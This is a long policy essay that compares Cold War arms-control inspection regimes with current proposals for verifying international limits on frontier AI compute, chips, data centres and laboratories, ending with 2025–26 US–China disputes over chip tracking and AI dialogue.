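At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's whole territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told him the same day that it looked like an espionage scheme. That May, however, the Soviet government had proposed international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to give warning of a surprise attack. As in 1947, it was willing to admit foreigners to known places but not to let them look round the country.

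The next agreements fit the prediction that Moscow would sign when access demands shrank. In the test-ban talks of 1962–63 it offered two or three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans would not go below seven. The two sides then settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests and required no inspectors. In 1972 they agreed to limit long-range missiles and to check compliance with their own satellites, and each promised not to obstruct the other's.

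The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 is an exception to this pattern. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit listed missile sites at short notice, naming the site only after they had landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. For up to thirteen years, Americans could also watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at both plants could weigh and measure what came out and look inside a few missile canisters a year, but they could not tour the plants.

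Even then, neither side could search unlisted places. American negotiators had asked for that right but dropped the request in 1987. They argued that a complete ban on the missiles made cheating easier to spot, but American officials and contractors had also begun to worry that Soviet inspectors would see secrets in U.S. plants.

Closing the Soviet Union to inspectors protected much less than it had in 1955, because American spy planes had flown over the country from 1956 and satellites from 1960. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a foreigner who learned the position of one missile base could not endanger them all. But both things were already true in the 1970s, when Leonid Brezhnev's government accepted foreign observers only for certain peaceful nuclear explosions, under a treaty that did not take effect until 1990. The new factor in the 1980s was Gorbachev, who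 wanted arms reductions and was loosening censorship at home. In September 1986 his government agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreigners inspect military exercises on Soviet soil, with no right of refusal. This sequence favours Bohr's view that control needed a more open Soviet Union, though the satellites probably made Gorbachev's choice easier.

Russia accepted a form of Eisenhower's idea in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. The Treaty on Open Skies opened the whole territory of its members to a fixed number of observation flights a year. It limited how much detail the cameras could record and let the country being observed insist that the observers fly in its own aircraft. Every member could buy copies of the pictures. Alexandrov had not asked for limits of this kind in 1946. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

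### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1993, went further than the missile treaty by allowing challenge inspections of undeclared places. Its negotiators worried about exposing unrelated military and commercial secrets, so they wrote rules for "managed access", in which the host can hide some things but must still answer the suspicion:

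1. **Request.** A member names the site and explains its concern to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation's 41-member council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The accused state has no vote.
2. **Notice.** The organisation tells the host which site it means at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
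3. **Perimeter.** The host can propose a different boundary, provided that it encloses the whole area in the request. If the two sides cannot agree, the host's boundary eventually stands. Meanwhile the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site.
4. **Entry.** The host must admit them within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors choose only some rooms, at random.
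5. **Other proof.** If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has nothing to do with chemical weapons.
6. **Report.** The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site, unless the host agrees to more. They report what they found and how well the host cooperated, and the council considers whether the state has broken the treaty.

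The host may have five days (120 hours) between notice and entry. In the earlier example of a uranium mine inside a closed military zone, the army could remove the refined metal in that time but not the waste. If the zone held only an ammunition store, the army could cover its vehicles and maps and let the inspectors test the rock only for uranium. The 1947 rules gave an honest but secretive government no such fairly safe way to clear itself. This kind of managed access would work less well for a small workshop, which the host could empty in five days.

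In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The 1998 law that implements the convention in the United States lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, although the treaty does not allow such refusals.

### How far these comparisons go

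Members of each later agreement gave up less than the Soviet Union would have under the majority plan in 1947. Euratom joined six countries on the same side of the Cold War, and France, the most determined of them to have a bomb, kept its weapons work outside inspection. The states that accepted full nuclear safeguards had promised to do without nuclear weapons, while the states that had them kept them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up one class of missile but kept large arsenals. Both also had large stocks of chemical weapons when they agreed to abolish them, so neither had to trust a rival with a monopoly.

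The comparisons also leave out bargains that failed before anyone drafted a treaty. Governments sign access clauses they can accept, so a list of signed agreements makes states look more willing to open their territory than they are. The delegates of 1947 had to invent the rules without the decades of inspection experience that negotiators had in the 1980s and 1990s.

Iran's 2015 agreement is perhaps the closest match, because a distrustful state accepted outside control of its ore and a majority vote on access while its main adversary kept its own weapons. But Iran denied having a weapons programme and was bargaining for relief from sanctions. Stalin almost certainly meant to finish his programme, and the Americans offered him no comparable reward for stopping it.

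## AI verification proposals: chips, data centres and laboratories

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, until it performs well. Using the finished model to answer users is called inference. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, need thousands of specialised chips for both training and inference. These chips sit in data centres, buildings full of networked computers, and the processing they supply is called compute. Researchers who want governments to limit AI by treaty have mostly proposed controlling chips, as the consultants of 1946 proposed controlling uranium.

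The proposal closest to the majority plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building such a system. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit some 2025 models had already exceeded, and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep all but small groups of AI chips at declared, monitored sites. The drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

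Other researchers study what governments could check, whatever rules they chose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to verify rules on models, data and code while keeping all three confidential. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, compares five kinds of agreement. It concludes that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but probably could be after five years of serious effort.

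### Ore and chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons for starting verification with compute. Frontier AI requires it, large installations are easy to detect, governments can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it. The consultants of 1946 used the first and last of these reasons to argue for controlling uranium.

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ever was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. The MIRI draft would place monitors along this supply chain, from the memory and processor factories to the declared sites where finished chips are installed. Any factory the monitors could not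 track would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap the world's annual chip output, much as the majority plan would have limited ore through quotas.

Chips are easier to account for than ore. In the uranium example, a mine operator could hide a 1 per cent loss by slightly understating the grade of his rock. Chips can carry serial numbers, so if a factory makes 10,000 and delivers 9,900, a hundred are missing and sampling error can't explain the gap. Scher and colleagues would also count a broken chip as working until officials had watched it being destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report good chips as scrap.

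But this exact accounting would cover only chips that monitors had followed from the factory, and owners have already installed millions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in, and Epoch's search for large data centres had located only about 15 per cent of the stock, or some 3 million chips.

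The supply of AI chips may widen, as the uranium supply did after Groves's confident report of 1945. China already makes some notable AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would be so large and complex, but they expect this to change if simpler chips become good enough. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they usually stay in service for only a few years and a hidden stock loses much of its value, while stored uranium keeps indefinitely.

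### Refineries and data centres

A data centre, like a uranium refinery, can serve more than one purpose, because the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a new model. The consultants wanted the Authority to own the refineries, but the AI proposals leave data centres with their owners and aim to measure what the chips are doing.

| Method | What an inspector learns | How far it has got by 2026 |
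|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Location, number and type of chips at declared sites | Treaty drafts only |
| On-chip attestation | Which software a chip has loaded | On sale for commercial use; doubtful against a determined state |
| Power metering | Whether chips are probably training a model | Tested, with some successful evasion |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether the operator's records are true | Parts tested; no complete system for rival states |
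| Joint approval by digital signature | Whether every party agreed to a training run | No prototype |
| Resident inspectors | Whatever they can see on the site | Long used in nuclear plants; only proposed for AI treaties |

The register would be the AI equivalent of Baruch's inventory of ore. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. It would then update the list every 90 days, and it would need approval to move chips, even within its own territory. The register would show a rival where a country's computing power was, though it would reveal little about any model.

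On-chip attestation lets a distant verifier check which software a chip has loaded. When the chip starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that software, and signs it with a secret key built into the silicon. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. Nvidia's recent chips support this, but Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that they were not designed with attacks by great powers in mind. China would also have to trust a key that an American company had put into the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' forecasts for stronger hardware of this kind ranged from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars.

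Attestation could also help locate chips. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, and live video tours of data centres as better established but fairly invasive. It suggests that governments test such methods through export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

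Power meters work from outside the chip. Chips that train a model together usually compute and then exchange results in step, so their power use has a rhythm that inference for thousands of separate users lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter could detect this kind of training even when the operator hid it among declared inference. The strongest evasion the researchers devised still went undetected after a day in about one run in seven. But it needed 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model, so an operator who needed 37,000 chips for an open run would need about 71,000 for a disguised one. The researchers tested only their own attacks, and a government with more time might find one that needs less compute. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a related paper, cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia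 chips, some with training hidden inside declared inference.

A meter reveals much less than an on-site visit would. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, meters added to existing chips can report energy use and communication patterns but not the contents of the computation. An inspector therefore could not use a meter to determine which model the chips were training or whether it was dangerous.

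### Re-running the work in a neutral building

The most ambitious proposals would let a state keep its computing secret and prove afterwards that it had obeyed the rules. In the version that Harack describes, both sides build and guard a neutral data centre. Combined with random sampling, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator does its work in its own data centre. Approved hardware records hashes of the models, data and code. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents, but the operator cannot change the contents later without producing different hashes.
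2. The inspectors pick some of the recorded work at random.
3. The operator brings the underlying data to the neutral data centre, where computers check that it matches the hashes.
4. The computers repeat the chosen work and run tests on it, using code that both sides have read.
5. The inspectors receive the result of the tests and nothing else.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of records. If an operator has falsified 1 per cent of its records, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same arithmetic applies to the random aerial surveys of 1947, but inspectors can repeat a calculation without flying over anyone's territory.

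Inspectors who check a computation by repeating it must be able to trust the comparison. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on rounding, or use the small differences to smuggle out a message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives identical results every time, provided that the verifier knows certain key settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers of AI companies that repeats blocks of training or inference in protected hardware and accepts small numerical differences. This tolerance makes the scheme easier to use on different machines, but gives a dishonest operator a little room to cheat.

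Whole training runs are harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes methods for proving how a model was trained as still in their infancy. The best demonstration so far that two parties can examine each other's secrets by computer involved three willing partners: the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack reports that they inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks governments and companies could now use this approach widely for commercial models, but not for state secrets.

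Re-running recorded work cannot expose work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors compare receipts and shipments of uranium. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total from power meters and other sensors. If the estimate were accurate to within 5 per cent at a site with 200,000 chips, the work of 10,000 chips could go undetected. In 90 days, those chips could do 27 times the work that the MIRI draft's limit allows. Baker and colleagues suggest adding independent checks, such as devices that read the traffic between chips and programmes that protect whistleblowers. They concede that the technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

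### Searching for undeclared chips

In 1946 the UN delegates needed permission to photograph Soviet territory. Satellites can now photograph it without permission, and they can find the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, unless the owner hides them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that they cite, a program trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

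The number of chips that a cheat must hide depends on the size of the training run. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35 per cent of full speed, 37,000 of them running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) deliver

37,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

One per cent of Epoch's world stock is 202,000 chips. If these were all as fast as an H100, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days and could do more than five such runs in 90 days. A single run in 90 days would need 37,000 chips, or 0.18 per cent of the stock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, draft agreements ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold in a given time varies by a factor of 1,000. The costs below use the MIRI draft's 2025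 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, excluding buildings and power.

| Operations in 90 days | H100s needed | Share of world stock | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 370 | 0.002% | 0.4 MW | $12 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 0.02% | 4 MW | $120 million |
| 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 0.18% | 37 MW | $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁷ | 370,000 | 1.8% | 370 MW | $12 billion |

With a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, a government would have to hide a power demand like a city's, and satellites would probably find the site. With a limit of 10²⁴, it could hide the chips in four containers. It could also split them among 25 rooms of 15 chips each, which is too few per room to require registration under the MIRI draft. The draft forbids scattering chips to evade the rules, but inspectors would first have to find the rooms. Scattered chips exchange data slowly, which hampers training, though Harack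 and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will overcome this.

Limits high enough to verify easily might still permit dangerous models. At the 10²⁶ level, satellites should notice an undisguised 37-megawatt site, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The operator could also split the chips among four ordinary-looking sites, each just too small for satellites to find reliably.

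A small hidden stock of chips is more useful than a small hidden stock of uranium ore. A government that diverted enough ore for one bomb still had to build a reactor or an enrichment plant. The holder of 37,000 chips needs power, cooling and skilled engineers but no comparable plant, and can reuse the chips for the next training run. However, one large model does not threaten other countries as directly as one bomb, and nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model.

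### A threshold that keeps falling

The amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs depends partly on physics. Better designs have reduced it, but more slowly than AI developers have reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. That number has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that trend continued, a model that takes 37,000 chips now would take about 12,000 in a year, 4,100 in two years and 1,400 in three. After about 14 months, the chips would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

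Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own, by the same research's estimate. A government that knew of such an idea and kept it secret could train a forbidden model with far fewer chips than the treaty's drafters had assumed.

The consultants of 1946 addressed a similar problem with low-grade ore by giving the Authority a right to survey again. Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict research itself, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They argue that otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter, and that monitoring those would be intolerable. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require knowing what researchers are working on, as well as counting chips.

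Uranium had few civilian uses in 1946, so a government could give up private mining without losing much in the short term. Companies now use AI chips for search, translation, medicine and much else, and a treaty that switched off chips whenever inspectors were uncertain would interrupt all of these uses. The MIRI draft tries to limit this by letting owners run existing models. Training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so the draft relies on slow cables to prevent training while still allowing existing models to run.

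### Who would hold the chips

The MIRI draft leaves chips in private hands. Large data centres would stay where they are, and owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues compare this remote use to renting computing from a cloud company.

The owner would still lose many of the usual rights of ownership. It could not move its chips, destroy them or use them for a large training run without approval. The coalition's technical body could order it to switch them off if inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, and the coalition might gain the power to disable them remotely. Euratom did nearly the reverse with enriched uranium, taking legal title but giving companies unlimited use. A government worried about sovereignty would probably find the MIRI version the heavier burden, because it restricts how the chips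 are used.

The draft also revives the consultants' "red light". Any cluster above the size limit outside a declared site would break the treaty, whatever its owner was doing with it. The draft adds a presumption that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to argue about intentions, just as they would not have had to under the ban on national mining. But AI chips have so many uses that a violation might well be a university's paperwork error, so it would be weaker evidence of danger than a secret uranium mine would have been in 1947.

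Some proposals involve shared custody. One is the neutral data centre, although it would hold only enough chips to check other people's work. Another would let chips start a large training run only after several governments had all signed with digital keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of this system and lists unsolved questions, such as what happens when one signatory fails to answer. The system would give each signatory a veto over the others' large training runs, which might appeal to a country that expected to be outvoted, as the Soviet Union did.

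Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool AI resources in a joint institution are verifiable today, because members can see what their own institution does. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up in the 1950s. Such an institution comes closest to the Authority's role as a builder and operator of plants. However, members could check a joint laboratory thoroughly and still know nothing about the chips each had kept at home.

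The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries to keep a strategic balance, whereas Scher and colleagues want to gather chips into fewer places, partly because they would be "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Under their draft treaty, pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence could count as self-defence. A government that joined would therefore give its rivals a list of its most important computing sites under a treaty that could be used to justify attacks on some of them. Vyshinsky only suspected that a survey would be used to identify targets. Large data centres are hard to hide, however, so the list would matter most for sites that rivals had not yet found.

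### Military sites and the right to refuse

Like the UN delegates of 1947, Scher and colleagues do not exempt military land, but they would let sensitive sites have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. They expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and admit that special treatment could look unfair to other members. Uranium deposits sometimes lie under army ranges, but a government can choose where to build a data centre, and Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would not help with chips inside weapons. They expect the use of those chips to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

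The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition's order, and officials could meanwhile inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

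The inspection order would require a consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The chemical treaty gives the accused state no vote, but the MIRI draft would restore the kind of veto that Mexico's amendment had tried to abolish, and the veto would apply even when the other great power was most worried. Scher and colleagues would also let both countries gather their own intelligence, and each would probably treat a blocked inspection as evidence against the other.

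A cheat with a day's warning could also hide chips more easily than a mine. The 370 chips in the smallest example fit in fewer than fifty servers, which weigh perhaps six tonnes in all. If a lorry took them away before monitoring began, inspectors would find an ordinary-looking room with cables and air conditioning, whereas a uranium mine leaves a heap of crushed rock. Sales records, electricity bills or a former employee might still reveal the operation.

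### Entry to laboratories

The MIRI draft would send people into laboratories to check that some research had stopped, whereas Bush's 1945 scheme would have opened them to spread knowledge. Under the draft, the United States and China could interview researchers, follow their employment, and place auditors in organisations whose work might be hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development, and give this as a reason to think the monitoring manageable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for this kind of treaty, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor declared high-risk organisations. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost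 privacy.

The risk that a visitor will take away something valuable is more serious in AI verification than it was in atomic control in 1946. Stealing ten tonnes of uranium requires a lorry and leaves a gap in the owner's stock, whereas the weights of a frontier model are a file, and a thief can make a working copy while leaving the original in place. A training method may be simple enough to remember. In the 1940s this risk existed mainly at the separation plants, but in an AI laboratory almost everything worth inspecting is knowledge that a visitor could take home.

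The MIRI draft protects secrets only partly. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and companies planning runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to show the coalition's technical body all their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of these runs in writing, on the spot, and could not carry storage devices out. One clause requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but another requires it to pass all its information unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments. Under the treaty, either government could therefore learn of new methods developed by the other country's companies.

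Harack's neutral data centre is meant to verify compliance without exposing the inspected side's other secrets. Both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it reports only what they agreed, whereas a human inspector remembers what he sees. The verifier may also have secrets to protect, because a test of whether a model can help to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and an operator who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to pass. If such a system worked, verifiers would need less access for a given level of confidence, and the two sides could more easily agree on how much to allow. The photographs that Professor Alexandrov objected to in 1946 could not be filtered in this way, because someone had to look at the whole picture to find a mine.

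No program of this kind can examine an undeclared computation or detect research done on paper. For those, Baker and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. These methods are available now, but their success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would let a researcher's own government oversee his interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. A researcher from a closed society would be unlikely to mention a secret project with an official from his own side in the room.

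## How governments and AI companies have responded to access demands

No government has accepted inspections like those in the MIRI draft or the Oxford report, but governments and companies faced smaller demands for access between 2025 and December 2026. American lawmakers wanted to know where exported AI chips were, safety researchers wanted to work inside AI laboratories, and European officials gained the power to examine models. The responses are only indirect evidence about a treaty, because none of these demands involved both sides having equal access to each other.

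### Tracking chips after their sale

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device) in its H20, a less advanced chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, according to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator demanded supporting documents as well.

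Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Within two weeks the authorities had urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work, according to unnamed people who knew of the guidance, cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

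Neither of the regulator's reasons was evidence about the H20 itself. The notice also conflated location checks with remote shutdown. A location check resembles a survey, since it shows the seller roughly where a chip is. A remote shutdown would let a foreign company or government stop a Chinese data centre from working, which is closer to the foreign control of industry that Gromyko said the Soviet Union would never accept.

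In this dispute China was also the party demanding access. To prove that a chip contains no hidden function, Nvidia would have to show Chinese officials its circuit designs and internal software, which it guards closely. Much like the honest but secretive government with the closed military zone, it had no safe way to prove its innocence.

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China. A draft from that July, on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025), lists several ways to check where a chip is:

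- **Audits.** Somebody visits the buyer's approved site periodically and counts the chips. An audit can reveal that some are missing but not where they went.
- **Certificates.** A company with its headquarters in the United States certifies that every chip is accounted for. It must show that it has kept continuous and secure control of them.
- **Pings.** The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, the timing check described in the previous section. A smuggler can defeat this by keeping the chip offline, although its silence would itself be suspicious.

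American critics objected on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that location checks could create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The Chinese regulator had a similar worry, but it suspected the American government rather than hackers.

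The industry's doubts about feasibility did not last. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In early December, Nvidia announced that it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use Nvidia's location software, which can supply data for US government audits. If Foster's account is right, the industry had presented a commercial objection as a technical one.

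A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). In July senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment (Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

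Pressure grew in November after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China. Beijing called the accusation unfounded. The administration had still not endorsed the three bills, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package.

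The US government gains this kind of access as a supplier. A foreign company that wants the best chips must accept tracking as a condition of sale, and no treaty is necessary. The consultants of 1946 expected international ownership of uranium to work in a similar way, since the Authority could set conditions for the fuel it leased. But a supplier loses this power over a customer that stops buying, and Beijing's guidance on the H20 pushed Chinese companies toward doing so.

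### Third countries and "long-arm jurisdiction"

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department saw a high risk that dealers in these countries would divert chips to China. It also gave foreign data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

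The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries.

Guo's complaint combines two of Vyshinsky's grounds, sovereignty and economic development. But Soviet delegates objected to foreigners on Soviet soil, whereas the November rule covers data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, so it affects their sovereignty at least as directly as China's. China has also tried to regulate trade outside its borders. In October 2025 it announced that foreign firms would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers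 and many other industries need. It suspended that rule a month later.

### What the two governments say about international control

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI products and services abroad. The later complaint about Nvidia fits that principle, since a chip that reports to a foreign government may conflict with local law. The principle would also bind Chinese suppliers overseas. The initiative supported discussion of AI governance within the United Nations, but it did not offer foreign inspectors entry to Chinese data centres or laboratories.

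President Xi Jinping has since stressed cooperation, saying at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warning that unequal access to the technology could create new injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). By access he meant the ability to use AI, as Brazil in 1947 had meant the use of its own thorium, and a government can want that kind of access while refusing to admit inspectors.

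The United States has moved a long way from its 1946 position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations, as Gromyko had in the same chamber. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". His administration uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI in general.

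In September, Trump was also reluctant to add new AI guardrails, openly citing his wish to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Soviet delegates could not use this argument in 1946 because their country was behind, so they could only accuse the Americans of protecting their lead.

Neither position is a refusal of inspection, because nobody had proposed a detailed inspection scheme to either government. Kratsios and Trump rejected international control as a whole. China endorsed cooperation in general terms, which is easy to do, as it was for Molotov in November 1946.

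### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. In the American text, it is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the next exchange is due "by" November, while in the Chinese text it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the exchange is due "in" November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

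On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general and said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

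The two governments met their deadline if the summit counted as the exchange. But neither Rediff nor VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any discussion of verification. VOA also reports that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement.

The incident channel requires very little access, since each government decides what to report. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963 was also useful, but it did not lead quickly to on-site inspection. An exchange of testing methods might go a little further towards inspection. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to test a model for a given danger, they would have part of what they need to run the same test in a neutral data centre.

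### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. One of its four safety measures was a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, notes that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

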